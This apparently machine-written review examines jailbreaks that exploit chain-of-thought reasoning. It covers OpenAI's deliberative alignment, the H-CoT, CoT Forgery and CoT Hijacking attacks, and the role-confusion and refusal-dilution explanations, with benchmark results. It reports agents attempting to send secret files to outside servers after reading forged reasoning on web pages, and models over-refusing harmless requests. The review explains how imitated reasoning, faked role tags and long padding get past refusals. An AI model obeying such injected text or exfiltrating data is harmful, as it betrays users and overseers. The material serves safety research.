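# Jailbreaks that exploit chain-of-thought reasoning, and whether reasoning makes AI models safer

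## How reasoning models check requests, and OpenAI's case that this makes them safer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought (CoT), before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, is an early example. Most of these steps concern the mathematics, code or prose that the user asked for, but the model can also use them to work out what a doubtful request amounts to and whether a rule forbids it.

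Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse. Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model gives the forbidden content. One study may count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, while another counts only replies detailed enough to be useful, so rates from different studies can seldom be compared directly. The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process (stop a running program). A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but would be useless, so a claim that a model is safer needs support from both its ASR and its over-refusal rate.

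A model works from a single stream of text that contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, any web page a search tool has fetched and the chain-of-thought so far. Role tags mark the source of each part, but the model has to learn from training how much weight to give the text behind each tag, and it learns this imperfectly. In the system card for o1 (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI (2024) describes training the model to rank system messages above those of outside developers, and developers' messages above users'. When a system message and a user message conflicted, o1 followed the system message in 78% of tests, compared with 68% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a chain-of-thought. Prompt injection exploits the model's imperfect weighting of sources by getting it to treat untrusted text, such as a passage on a web page, as an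 instruction.

### Deliberative alignment

In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI argued that reasoning makes models safer. It blamed jailbreaks on two features of ordinary safety training. Models had to answer at once, without time to reason through complicated or borderline requests. They also had to infer the safety rules from large sets of labelled examples, without being shown the rules themselves.

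The second complaint is about how models learn a safety policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people compare or rate a model's replies, and training pushes the model towards the replies they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a method from the rival developer Anthropic, another model rates the replies using a list of written principles. Either way, the policy shapes the labels, but the model being trained doesn't see it and has to infer it from them. The model may learn the superficial features of the examples more closely than the rule behind them. A jailbreak that changes the form of a request but keeps its content can then succeed.

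Researchers outside OpenAI have since found support for this account. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) used causal interventions, which alter a model to see how its behaviour changes. They concluded that models often reject harmful prompts without deeper reasoning about why the prompts are harmful. Like OpenAI, they responded by training the model to reason.

OpenAI's remedy is deliberative alignment, a four-step method that teaches a model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering.

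1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model for helpfulness alone, on no safety data. This model can reason well but has had no instruction in what to refuse.
2. OpenAI gives this model prompts that touch on safety, each with the relevant part of the policy placed in the system message. With the policy in view, the model writes chains-of-thought that cite it and apply it. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
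3. OpenAI strips the policy out of the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains: the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The model now has to produce reasoning about a policy that is no longer in front of it, and can only do so by absorbing the content into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model works through more prompts, and a grader with access to the policy supplies a reward.

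In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) say a large part of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write example answers or chains of thought by hand. They argue that as models become more capable, fewer people are qualified to label their output, so safety training that depends on such people would fall behind. They also ran ablations, experiments that leave out part of the training to see what it contributes. They found that fine-tuning on reasoning gives the model a strong starting disposition, and that reinforcement learning then refines its reasoning about safety. They hope for models that are "right for the right reasons".

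OpenAI illustrates the intended behaviour with a sample of o1's reasoning. A user had used a simple letter cipher to disguise a request for help evading the police. In its chain-of-thought, o1 decoded the message, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the policy on illegal behaviour and refused. Any check that relies on a request's resemblance to harmful ones would have missed the enciphered text, but o1 worked out what it meant first.

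A single transcript is weak evidence, and a chain-of-thought that cites a rule may not have caused the refusal. The results of the training are easier to measure.

### o1 against GPT-4o

OpenAI tested for both kinds of error. For jailbreaks it used StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that combines forbidden requests with known attack techniques. Under its strict metric, goodness@0.1, testers apply every jailbreak in the set to each forbidden request, average the safety scores of the worst tenth of the responses, then average across all requests. The score approximates how safely the model responds to an attacker who already knows which techniques work best on each request. For over-refusal OpenAI used XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts with alarming wording.

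OpenAI (2025) listed the scores side by side in the system card for GPT-4.5, which is larger than GPT-4o and also answers without a chain-of-thought. In every row below, 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, goodness@0.1 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Jailbreaks from human testers | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Harder refusal test | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| XSTest (harmless prompts answered) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
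| Attack set created for o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Attack set created for deep research | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The StrongREJECT row is OpenAI's main evidence, and o1's lead there is very large. Size and recency don't explain it, because GPT-4.5, which was newer than o1 and the largest model OpenAI had built, did slightly worse than GPT-4o. Extra refusals don't explain it either, since o1 answered more of the harmless XSTest prompts than either of the other models. The gap in answering harmless requests was even larger on a separate test with images, where GPT-4o complied with only 48% of them and o1 with 96%. Safe responses to harmful requests on that test were slightly less frequent, at 96% for o1 compared with 99% for GPT-4o.

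o1's advantage depended on the choice of attacks, since the three models scored nearly the same on jailbreaks collected from human testers. Its lead over GPT-4o on the harder refusal test also shrank over time. In December 2024 OpenAI reported 0.713 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for o1. By February GPT-4o's score had risen to 0.83 while o1's was unchanged, which suggests that the test was the same and that an update to a model without reasoning had closed more than half of the gap.

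The last two rows come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways to break a model. OpenAI built the first set from attacks on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and o3-mini gave safe output on 26% of it. OpenAI called this "not unexpected", since the attacks were aimed at that model, and the figure doesn't show how often o3-mini fails in general. It does show that testers trying to break a reasoning model could find many attacks that worked. The second set came from work on deep research, OpenAI's research agent. On that set, o1 scored 0.68, well above GPT-4o, but its output was still unsafe on about a third of the prompts.

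### Giving the same model longer to think

o1 and GPT-4o differ in two respects at once: o1 reasons before it answers, and it has had different safety training. The scores can't tell these apart. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, came closer to isolating the reasoning. Working at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early versions of o1, they attacked the same model at different levels of inference-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering, which here means mostly the length of its reasoning.

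They did no adversarial training for these tasks, which would have meant training the models on examples of the attacks. The usual defence against jailbreaks relies on such training, and the authors compare it to "whack-a-mole", because developers patch known attacks and attackers find new ones. Longer reasoning would be a different sort of defence, since it requires no knowledge of the attack and also improves the model's ordinary work.

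Most of the tasks had an artificial but clear rule. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. In another, the model answered a factual question from a web page where the researchers had inserted hostile instructions, and the attacker won if the model printed a particular word. A third task tested compliance with a few unambiguous rules from OpenAI's specification of model behaviour. The image-recognition tasks used pictures that tend to mislead classifiers.

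The researchers ran attacks of varying strength against these. Some filled the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. Others used a second model that made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. A third kind optimised the input mathematically using access to the defending model's internals, which ordinary users do not have.

On the mathematical tasks, stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed strength, the example-filled attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The web-page attacks showed the same trend in most settings. The success rate sometimes rose before it fell, because with very little reasoning the model could not work out the pattern the attacker wanted it to follow. Longer reasoning also helped the model resist almost all of the optimised inputs, although a sufficiently powerful version still succeeded at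 every level of reasoning the team tried.

In a trial closer to real misuse, forty human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They tried to get it to produce erotic, extremist, illicit or self-harm content that broke policy. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between differed little, at 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9. The researchers then took the prompts that had worked at one level and tried them at the others. Of these, 36% succeeded at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The testing was blind and randomised, which makes this some of the better evidence in the paper, but the effect was modest.

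#### Where more reasoning did not help

The most important exception that Zaremba and colleagues report concerns the kind of request people usually associate with jailbreaks. They let an attacking model freely rephrase the forbidden questions from StrongREJECT, and it succeeded within a few attempts, however long the defending model reasoned. They attribute this to ambiguity, because much of the information is dual-use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses. Once the attacker removes the sign of bad intent, the policy may allow the model to answer the new question, but the automatic grader still compares the answer with the original, malicious one. On this reading, the grader wrongly penalized the model for answers that followed its rules.

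That is a reasonable defence of the model but a weaker defence of the safety claim, because a person who wanted the information for a bad purpose would have got some of it. How much that matters depends on whether the answers contained anything dangerous or only general remarks, and the authors note that even human judges often disagreed about this. If this was a failure, it came from the policy or from the impossibility of knowing a stranger's intent, and a model can't fill gaps in a policy by reasoning about it.

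To explain the limits of their result, the authors compare a safety specification to a law, which may have gaps, and the model to a judge who applies it to a case. They used clear, fixed specifications and tested only whether models applied them more reliably when given more time. o1-preview and o1-mini mostly did. The authors leave the problem of writing a specification without loopholes to other research.

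They also list what a safe response to an attack requires. Someone must have written a specification, and the model must know it, be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases, and be able to separate its input into parts so that it doesn't mistake data for instructions. They say longer reasoning helps the model apply the specification but doesn't completely solve that problem. Their work does not address the other requirements. Separating the input matters most for H-CoT, an attack published a month later that imitates the model's own reasoning.

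Reasoning itself creates two further weaknesses. If safety depends on thinking for long enough, an attacker can try to cut the thinking short. The team built such an attack, called "Think Less", which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for it, because an unusually short chain-of-thought is easy to detect. The team also checked whether their other attacks worked by shortening the reasoning, and found that in most cases its length had hardly changed. The second weakness is that a model can fall into long, unproductive thinking, which the team calls "nerd-sniping" and suggests attackers might exploit. The length of a chain-of-thought is therefore not a reliable measure of its quality, an issue examined in later tests of longer reasoning.

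### Current models

OpenAI has since replaced all of these models but kept the method, deliberative alignment. *GPT-5 Safe Completions* explains that GPT-5's safety training builds on it. The StrongREJECT benchmark soon stopped distinguishing between models. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the two successors to o1 gave safe output on 97% and 96% of its prompts, by a simpler measure than goodness@0.1.

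For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company therefore used harder tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking disallowed help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted malicious instructions planted in third-party content 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. The card also covers tests with fixed jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and with attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for harmful content) that protect it in public use.

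It is hard to say how much of this progress is due to reasoning. OpenAI repeats in the card that reasoning helps its models to "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules", but it credits Astra's gains to robustness training. Automated attackers generated some of the data for that training, which makes it a form of adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues had left adversarial training out to see what reasoning could do without it.

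Outside testers have continued to find gaps. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, the UK government's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many hacking requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some of them within hours. The summary adds that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks reported to it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused even straightforward requests for help evading the screening meant to stop biological misuse, although earlier models tested the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of the requests.

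## The H-CoT attack and the argument that visible reasoning is a weakness

OpenAI argues that a model becomes harder to trick when it reasons about a request before answering. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the written reasoning also gives attackers something to copy. The team, from Duke University and the consulting firm Accenture, called its attack "hijacking chain-of-thought", or H-CoT. The attack raised the success rate against o1 from under 1% to almost 95%.

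Kuo and colleagues' argument starts from a compromise in OpenAI's policy, which lets models discuss harmful topics in general terms for educational purposes. A model that follows this policy can't refuse by topic alone, so it has to judge each request. It does some of that judging in its chain-of-thought, which ChatGPT showed to users in summarised form. An attacker who reads the summaries learns how the model interprets its rules and the style in which it reasons. H-CoT relies mainly on the style. Kuo and colleagues argue that text in this style can steer what a model writes next, because developers train models to follow instructions.

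### Imitating the check and imitating the work

Kuo and colleagues divide a model's chain of thought into a justification phase, in which the model considers whether its policy allows an answer, and an execution phase, in which it works out how to give one. The phases can alternate several times, but a model that decides to refuse often never reaches the execution phase.

The team first imitated the justification phase by adding to each forbidden request a false statement that it complied with policy, but o1 kept refusing. When they then imitated only the execution phase, using text modelled on o1's reasoning about harmless related questions, o1 usually went ahead with the task.

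The H-CoT paper explains the difference using two ideas from information theory. The first is entropy, which measures uncertainty. In the paper's account, a model solving a problem looks for execution steps that minimise *H*(execution | request), the uncertainty about those steps that remains once it has read the request. The second is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper describes the safety check as maximising *I*(request and justification; policy), which amounts to looking for a close match with the rules.

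A false justification gives the check one short claim to compare with the policy. Because the claim conflicts with the policy, the model writes a new justification that ends in refusal. The authors say this happened even when they also supplied imitated execution steps. Execution steps alone contain no claim about policy, so the check has to assess a whole line of reasoning. This is harder, and the model's training to find solutions pulls it towards finishing the task.

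Kuo and colleagues call this "a valuable analogy" and say it is not a formal proof. They measured neither quantity. The formula for the check also fails when taken literally, because mutual information relates two things that vary, and with a fixed policy its value is always zero. The idea is plausible without the formula. A model may detect a plain lie about its rules more easily than it recognizes that it should never have started a task. But Kuo and colleagues built the explanation to fit what they had seen in o1, and other reasoning models behaved differently. With DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, they left the justification text in and the attack still worked. They suggest that those developers gave safety a lower priority in training.

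### The benchmark and the results

For their tests, the team wrote Malicious-Educator, a benchmark of 50 requests in ten categories of crime, including fraud, terrorism and human trafficking. In each request, the user poses as an instructor preparing class material but asks for criminal methods rather than advice on prevention. They chose requests that o1 refused despite the claimed teaching purpose.

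They tested OpenAI's models in January 2025, sending each request 10 times to o1 and o3-mini and 5 times to the other models. They used the ChatGPT website for o1 and o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, and OpenAI's programming interface for a pre-release version of o3-mini. They counted an attempt as failed if the model refused or if it replied without the criminal content, for instance by offering comfort when the request concerned self-harm. A ChatGPT model rated the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 5, and failed attempts scored 0.

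| Model | ASR without H-CoT | ASR with H-CoT | Mean harm rating without H-CoT | Mean harm rating with H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 4.30 |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% | 0.04 | 4.57 |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% | 0.40 | 4.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% | 3.77 | 4.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100.0% | 4.28 | 4.71 |

For o1, successes rose from 4 to 473 out of 500 attempts. The attack worked at least 75% of the time in every category of crime. Sampling error can't explain a change this large, even though the 500 attempts covered only 50 different requests.

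The same experiments partly support OpenAI. DeepInception, an older attack that hides a request inside fiction, succeeded against o1 in only 1.0% of attempts. SelfCipher, which disguises the request as a kind of code, succeeded in 32.0%, but its mean harm rating was 0.50 out of 5. Since failures score zero, its successes averaged about 1.6, compared with about 4.5 for H-CoT's. Kuo and colleagues credit o1's safety reasoning with making older attacks increasingly obsolete, and they rank OpenAI's models as the safest they tested, ahead of R1 and Gemini. o1 also compared a false justification with the policy it had learned and rejected it, as deliberative alignment should make it do.

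### How far the results support the argument

The fall in refusals given in the abstract, "from 98% to below 2%", matches none of the averages. Under H-CoT, o1 still withheld the content in 5.4% of attempts, o1-pro in 2.4% and o3-mini in 2.0%. Gemini's rate fell to zero, but it started at 8.4%. The abstract's figure may cover only outright refusals, since the averages also count evasive replies as withholding, or it may describe single categories such as drug offences, where o1's rate fell to 1.4%. The title's "o1/o3" is also too broad, because o3-mini was the only o3 model tested.

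The results for R1 and Gemini provide little evidence about whether H-CoT can defeat a safety check, because each model already gave harmful content at least once in five tries for 48 of the 50 requests with only the teaching frame. R1 often displayed a harmful answer in full before its safety filter replaced it with an apology. Gemini's answers do provide some evidence that the reasoning the team supplied steers a model, since they tended to reproduce its tone and the number of schemes in it.

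A more serious gap is that Kuo and colleagues never tried the attack on a model that answers without reasoning. If it had worked as well on GPT-4o as on o1, the weakness would be common to language models in general. They also didn't test the same content written in a style unlike the model's reasoning, so their results can't separate the effect of imitating that reasoning from the effect of adding material on the topic.

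In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran H-CoT against five models that they classed as non-reasoning, using harmful requests from an older benchmark, AdvBench. The attack succeeded on 84% of requests with GPT-4o, 98% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which predates o1, and between 80% and 90% with each of the other three. Li and colleagues allowed up to ten tries per request and didn't report success rates for these models without the attack, so it is unclear how much H-CoT added. The results do suggest that the attack can work on models with no chain-of-thought to hijack.

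The o3-mini result complicates the argument that visible reasoning is a weakness, because hiding o3-mini's reasoning gave it no evident protection while the reasoning of a related model, o1, was visible. The interface the team used for o3-mini didn't show its reasoning, so they reused the text they had prepared from o1's. They write that the attack did somewhat worse on o3-mini and suggest this mismatch as the reason, but by their own figures it did better, at 98.0% compared with 94.6% for o1.

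### Did competition weaken o1?

Kuo and colleagues tested o1 again in February 2025 and found that it had become less safe in several categories. In the meantime, DeepSeek had released R1 at a much lower cost than OpenAI's models. The researchers suggest, and repeat in their recommendations, that OpenAI may have traded safety for better performance and lower cost as competition increased.

The timing shows only a correlation. The team had no evidence of what OpenAI changed or why, and they found that connecting through a different country's internet address also altered o1's behaviour, so factors other than competition were involved. The choice of requests also biases the comparison. The team selected the benchmark because o1 refused it in January, when the success rate without an attack was 0.8%, so almost any change to the model would look like a decline, even if the new version refused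 other harmful requests more often. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, similarly says that claims about updates or competitive pressure need controls over time that are not available.

### Retests on later models

Two other teams have since tested H-CoT. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, tried it on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded 60% of the time with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% with OpenAI's o4-mini, 66% with xAI's Grok 3 Mini, and only 11% with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are well below those in the original paper, but the models, requests and judging all differed, so the drop doesn't show that developers had fixed the weakness. Claude also did well against the two other published attacks in the comparison, which succeeded 22% and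 5% of the time, so its resistance to H-CoT may have had little to do with imitated reasoning in particular.

Li and colleagues tried H-CoT on two sets of 50 requests, which makes it possible to see how much the choice of requests matters.

| Reasoning model | H-CoT's ASR on AdvBench requests | H-CoT's ASR on Malicious-Educator |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 54% | 98% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 100% |
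| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 90% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 36% | not tested |

The same attack gained 44 percentage points on o1-mini when the requests came from Kuo and colleagues' own benchmark. Either the teaching frame accounts for much of the attack's success, or the attack text suits the requests it was first written for. Reasoning-style text also had no clear advantage on the weaker models. CodeAttack, an older method that presents requests as programming tasks, scored 96% on R1 and 94% on Qwen3, slightly above H-CoT. Only the new attack that Li and colleagues proposed beat H-CoT on o3-mini or GPT-5. H-CoT led the next best attack by a wide margin on o3-mini (86% against 56%) and a narrow one on GPT-5 (36% against 30%).

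The retests may understate what a determined attacker could achieve with H-CoT. Both teams were comparing it with new attacks of their own, so they had less reason to make it work well than its inventors, Kuo and colleagues, who had prepared their material by hand for each request. The newest reasoning model in either set, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced it.

### Recommendations and the companies' positions

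Kuo and colleagues' first recommendation is to hide the model's safety reasoning from users, including the justification phase and any hints about policy in the execution phase. They welcomed a change to the o3-mini website that replaced the displayed reasoning with the word "None" for some dangerous requests. But they accept that hiding the reasoning is not enough, because text taken from one model worked on others.

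They therefore also propose separating any reasoning-like text in a prompt from the request itself. The system would judge the request alone and discard the added reasoning if the request was dangerous. This addresses the requirement, which Zaremba and colleagues had listed but not tested, that a model can tell the parts of its input apart. Separation would be harder when the harmful purpose is spread through the whole prompt. More broadly, the H-CoT paper proposes safety training that teaches models to understand a user's intent, with better data to support it, and calls on companies not to neglect safety as they compete on reasoning.

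None of the three companies whose models the team attacked appears to have published a reply. OpenAI may have received the findings directly, since it had given two of the researchers early access to o3-mini for safety testing and the paper served as their final report. OpenAI wrote in its *o3 mini system card* that reasoning about safety policies offers "new avenues" for making models safer and more robust.

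OpenAI had already taken some of the precautions that the H-CoT paper recommends. It began showing fuller summaries of o3-mini's reasoning on 6 February 2025, before the paper appeared. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, the company said it would keep the raw chain-of-thought hidden and use a processing step to remove "unsafe" reasoning from the summaries.

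Anthropic, whose models were not in the original tests, acknowledged the general risk when it introduced visible reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet later that month. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news report on the release, says one of the company's concerns was that the displayed text could reveal flaws for malicious actors to exploit. Anthropic still chose to show the reasoning, as a research preview. Anthropic's *visible extended thinking* says that seeing the reasoning helps users check answers, and that its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception.

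Academic researchers have responded more directly by using H-CoT to test defences. *Self-ReSET* (2026) proposes training models to recover from unsafe reasoning. It tests two smaller models derived from R1, using the attack prompts that Kuo and colleagues released for R1 itself.

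## Two explanations of why such attacks work

Kuo and colleagues explained H-CoT only by analogy. Two later teams, each with its own attack, examined the internal activity of open models, whose weights anyone can download. One team concluded that a model can process an attacker's text as if it were its own reasoning. The other concluded that long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken the internal signal that leads a model to refuse.

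### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models judge the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its role tag, a mistake the paper calls role confusion. On this account, a model trusts text written in the style of reasoning as it would its own conclusions, whoever wrote it.

To measure it they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Ordinary conversations would have made poor training material, because text with the reasoning tag also sounds like reasoning, and the probe couldn't have learned the effect of one without the other. The team instead took passages of web text and placed each one inside five tags in turn, for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer and the output of a tool. The words stayed the same, so the probe could learn only the trace that the tag itself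 leaves. For each token (a word or part of a word) it then estimates how likely the model is to be treating that token as reasoning, a score the team calls CoTness:

CoTness(*t*) = *P*(reasoning | *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the model's internal state at token *t*.

The team applied the probe to a single conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages and the model's answers averaged 3% and 5%. The reasoning still scored 83% when the team removed every tag, and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's. The probe had learned only about tags, yet it responded to style, which suggests that the model represents the two in much the same way. A larger test, with 200 conversations and four open models, gave a similar result for a different pair of roles.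 Text written by users still had a user score of 76–88% when the team tagged it as tool output.

#### The attack and its ablations

CoT Forgery pairs a harmful request with a passage that sounds like the model's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. Ye and colleagues tried it with the 313 requests in StrongREJECT on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The forgery raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0–4% to more than 80% on both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to 17–52% on the GPT-5 series. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss and o4-mini by deliberative alignment. The attack also succeeded 74–92% of the time on three models from other companies.

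The team hid forged reasoning in web pages that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) had to summarise. The agent tried to send a secret file to an outside server in 56–70% of runs. With an ordinary injection, it tried in 0–2% of runs on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%.

Two ablations give the best evidence about why the forgeries work. In one, the team replaced the forged arguments with absurd ones that made permission depend on irrelevant facts, such as what the user was wearing. The absurd arguments worked about as well as the plausible ones, with success rates of 60% and 63%. In the other, a second model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose without changing its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the sentence structure lowered it to 26%, and replacing a single characteristic two-word phrase lowered it to 42%.

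The argument's style therefore mattered much more than its quality. The second ablation also controlled for the addition of material on the topic, which the H-CoT study did not. The rewritten forgeries contained the same material, so adding it can't alone explain the effect.

The probe links this behaviour to the model's internal state. Forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, and rewriting the forged text cut this to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. Half of the attempts used rewritten text, so part of this difference repeats the result of the style ablation. The probe also needs access to a model's internals, so for o4-mini and GPT-5 the evidence for role confusion comes only from the ablations.

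#### Style is not the only cue

Later studies support the general idea but find a smaller role for style. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in a document that an agent had to summarise. The instructions failed in all 400 runs when written as an ordinary user's request. When they were written in the reasoning style of the target, MiniMax-M2.5, and enclosed in imitation reasoning tags, they succeeded in 42% of runs on one task and 50% on another. Those rates fell to 8% and 10% without the tags. The attack was less effective against a second model, GLM-5.2, where the highest success rate was 16%. The text in each model's own style came from that model's reasoning about the same task, so it also contained a plan the model was inclined to follow. The paper acknowledges that this may account for some of the effect.

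The effect of removing the imitation tags suggests that models don't judge who wrote a text by style alone. The result still fits the broader claim that models rely on cues anyone can imitate, because an attacker can fake tags as well as style. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that the mix of cues varies between models. When they asked models who had sent a passage, fake formatting fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash but misleading wording hardly ever did, while GPT-5.4 was more easily fooled by wording. Their attacks imitated the user rather than the model's reasoning. When they combined misleading wording with fake formatting, several recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, carried out the fake user's task more than 95% of the time.

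In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) independently tested the probe, adapting it to measure whether injected text registered as a system instruction. On two open models, its scores distinguished successful injections from harmless text better than they distinguished failed injections from harmless text, as role confusion predicts. A measure of how far a model's attention had moved away from the user's instruction distinguished successful injections from harmless text even better. Role confusion may therefore be one part of a longer process by which injected text comes to control an answer.

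### Refusal dilution

Zhao and colleagues explain a different attack, CoT Hijacking, which surrounds a harmful request with long harmless reasoning, such as the solution to a logic puzzle. Its success rate on 100 HarmBench requests was 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for o4-mini, 100% for Grok 3 Mini and 94% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The Claude result stands out because H-CoT had mostly failed against that model.

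An automated process revised the prompts in response to the target's behaviour, so these rates apply to an attacker who can keep trying. The attack may also disguise the request to some extent. In the paper's GPT-5 example, the request appears in altered form as part of the puzzle, and the answer is a scene about protecting trade secrets. An automated judge counted the successes, and it is uncertain how useful such answers would be to an attacker.

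The team's explanation is that long reasoning dilutes the model's signal to refuse. The researchers first tested the effect of reasoning length on s1-32B, an open model built for such experiments, using harmful requests without any puzzle. The attack success rate was 27% when they cut the reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% at its natural length and 80% when the prompt encouraged long reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found the opposite trend with o1-preview and o1-mini. However, the longest condition also changed the prompt, and s1-32B had no training in deliberative alignment. Extra reasoning may make a model safer if it has learned to use that reasoning to check requests, and less safe otherwise.

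#### Measurements inside Qwen3-14B

Zhao and colleagues made their internal measurements on Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model. Earlier research on ordinary language models had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. The team showed that this direction controls refusal in Qwen3-14B too. Removing it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it while the model processed harmless requests cut the share it answered from 94% to 1%.

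They could then measure the strength of the refusal signal as

*R* = ⟨*h*_last, *v*_refusal⟩

where *h*_last is the model's internal state at the last token, *v*_refusal is the refusal direction (scaled to length one), and the brackets denote the inner product, which gives the amount of one that lies along the other. They took a chain-of-thought of about 47,000 tokens in which the model solved a puzzle, and removed text from the middle to make shorter versions, down to about 1,000 tokens. The longer the reasoning, the weaker the refusal signal for harmful requests in the model's later layers.

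The proposed cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. On this account, the harmful words receive a smaller share of attention as harmless reasoning accumulates. The team measured the ratio of attention on the harmful words to attention on the puzzle's words in the prompt. It fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, the most that the computer's memory allowed. The team also disabled attention heads, small components that each direct attention in their own way. Disabling the heads with the largest drops in this ratio weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number of random heads.

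Together these measurements make dilution a credible explanation of why the attack works on Qwen3-14B. However, attention fell by only about a sixth, and it was measured over a much shorter range than the refusal signal. The attack worked best on closed models, where nobody outside the companies can make the same measurements.

#### Reasoning or long inputs?

CoT Hijacking pads the prompt with text containing a puzzle, so both the prompt and the model's reasoning get longer. The Qwen3-14B experiment partly separates these effects, because it varied the length of the reasoning while keeping the prompt the same. But the team did not test an equal amount of harmless text of another kind, such as a long story. If that weakened the signal just as much, the weakness would lie in how models handle long inputs, and reasoning would just be a common way of producing them.

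Length seems to matter even without reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that text registers less strongly as a system instruction the later it comes in the input, and that adding the system tag made no difference. Illendula and colleagues report preliminary tests in which longer inputs weakened a system prompt's protection.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the attack on GPT-5-mini, with 50 requests at each of three settings for reasoning effort. It succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low and 34 (68%) at high, and these differences could easily be chance. The attack worked about as well at minimal effort as at high, which suggests that much of its success comes from the prompt rather than from reasoning. The test is less decisive because Zhao and colleagues were unsure whether the effort setting directly controls the length of the chain-of-thought. They nevertheless write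 that their findings "directly challenge" the assumption that longer reasoning improves robustness. That claim is fair for s1-32B and Qwen3-14B, but the GPT-5-mini result shows no trend in either direction.

Refusal dilution also can't explain CoT Forgery. The rewritten forgeries mostly failed, even though they added a full paragraph of text, as the originals did. The two explanations are compatible because they describe different attacks, but neither explains both.

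### Why did forged justifications fail on o1?

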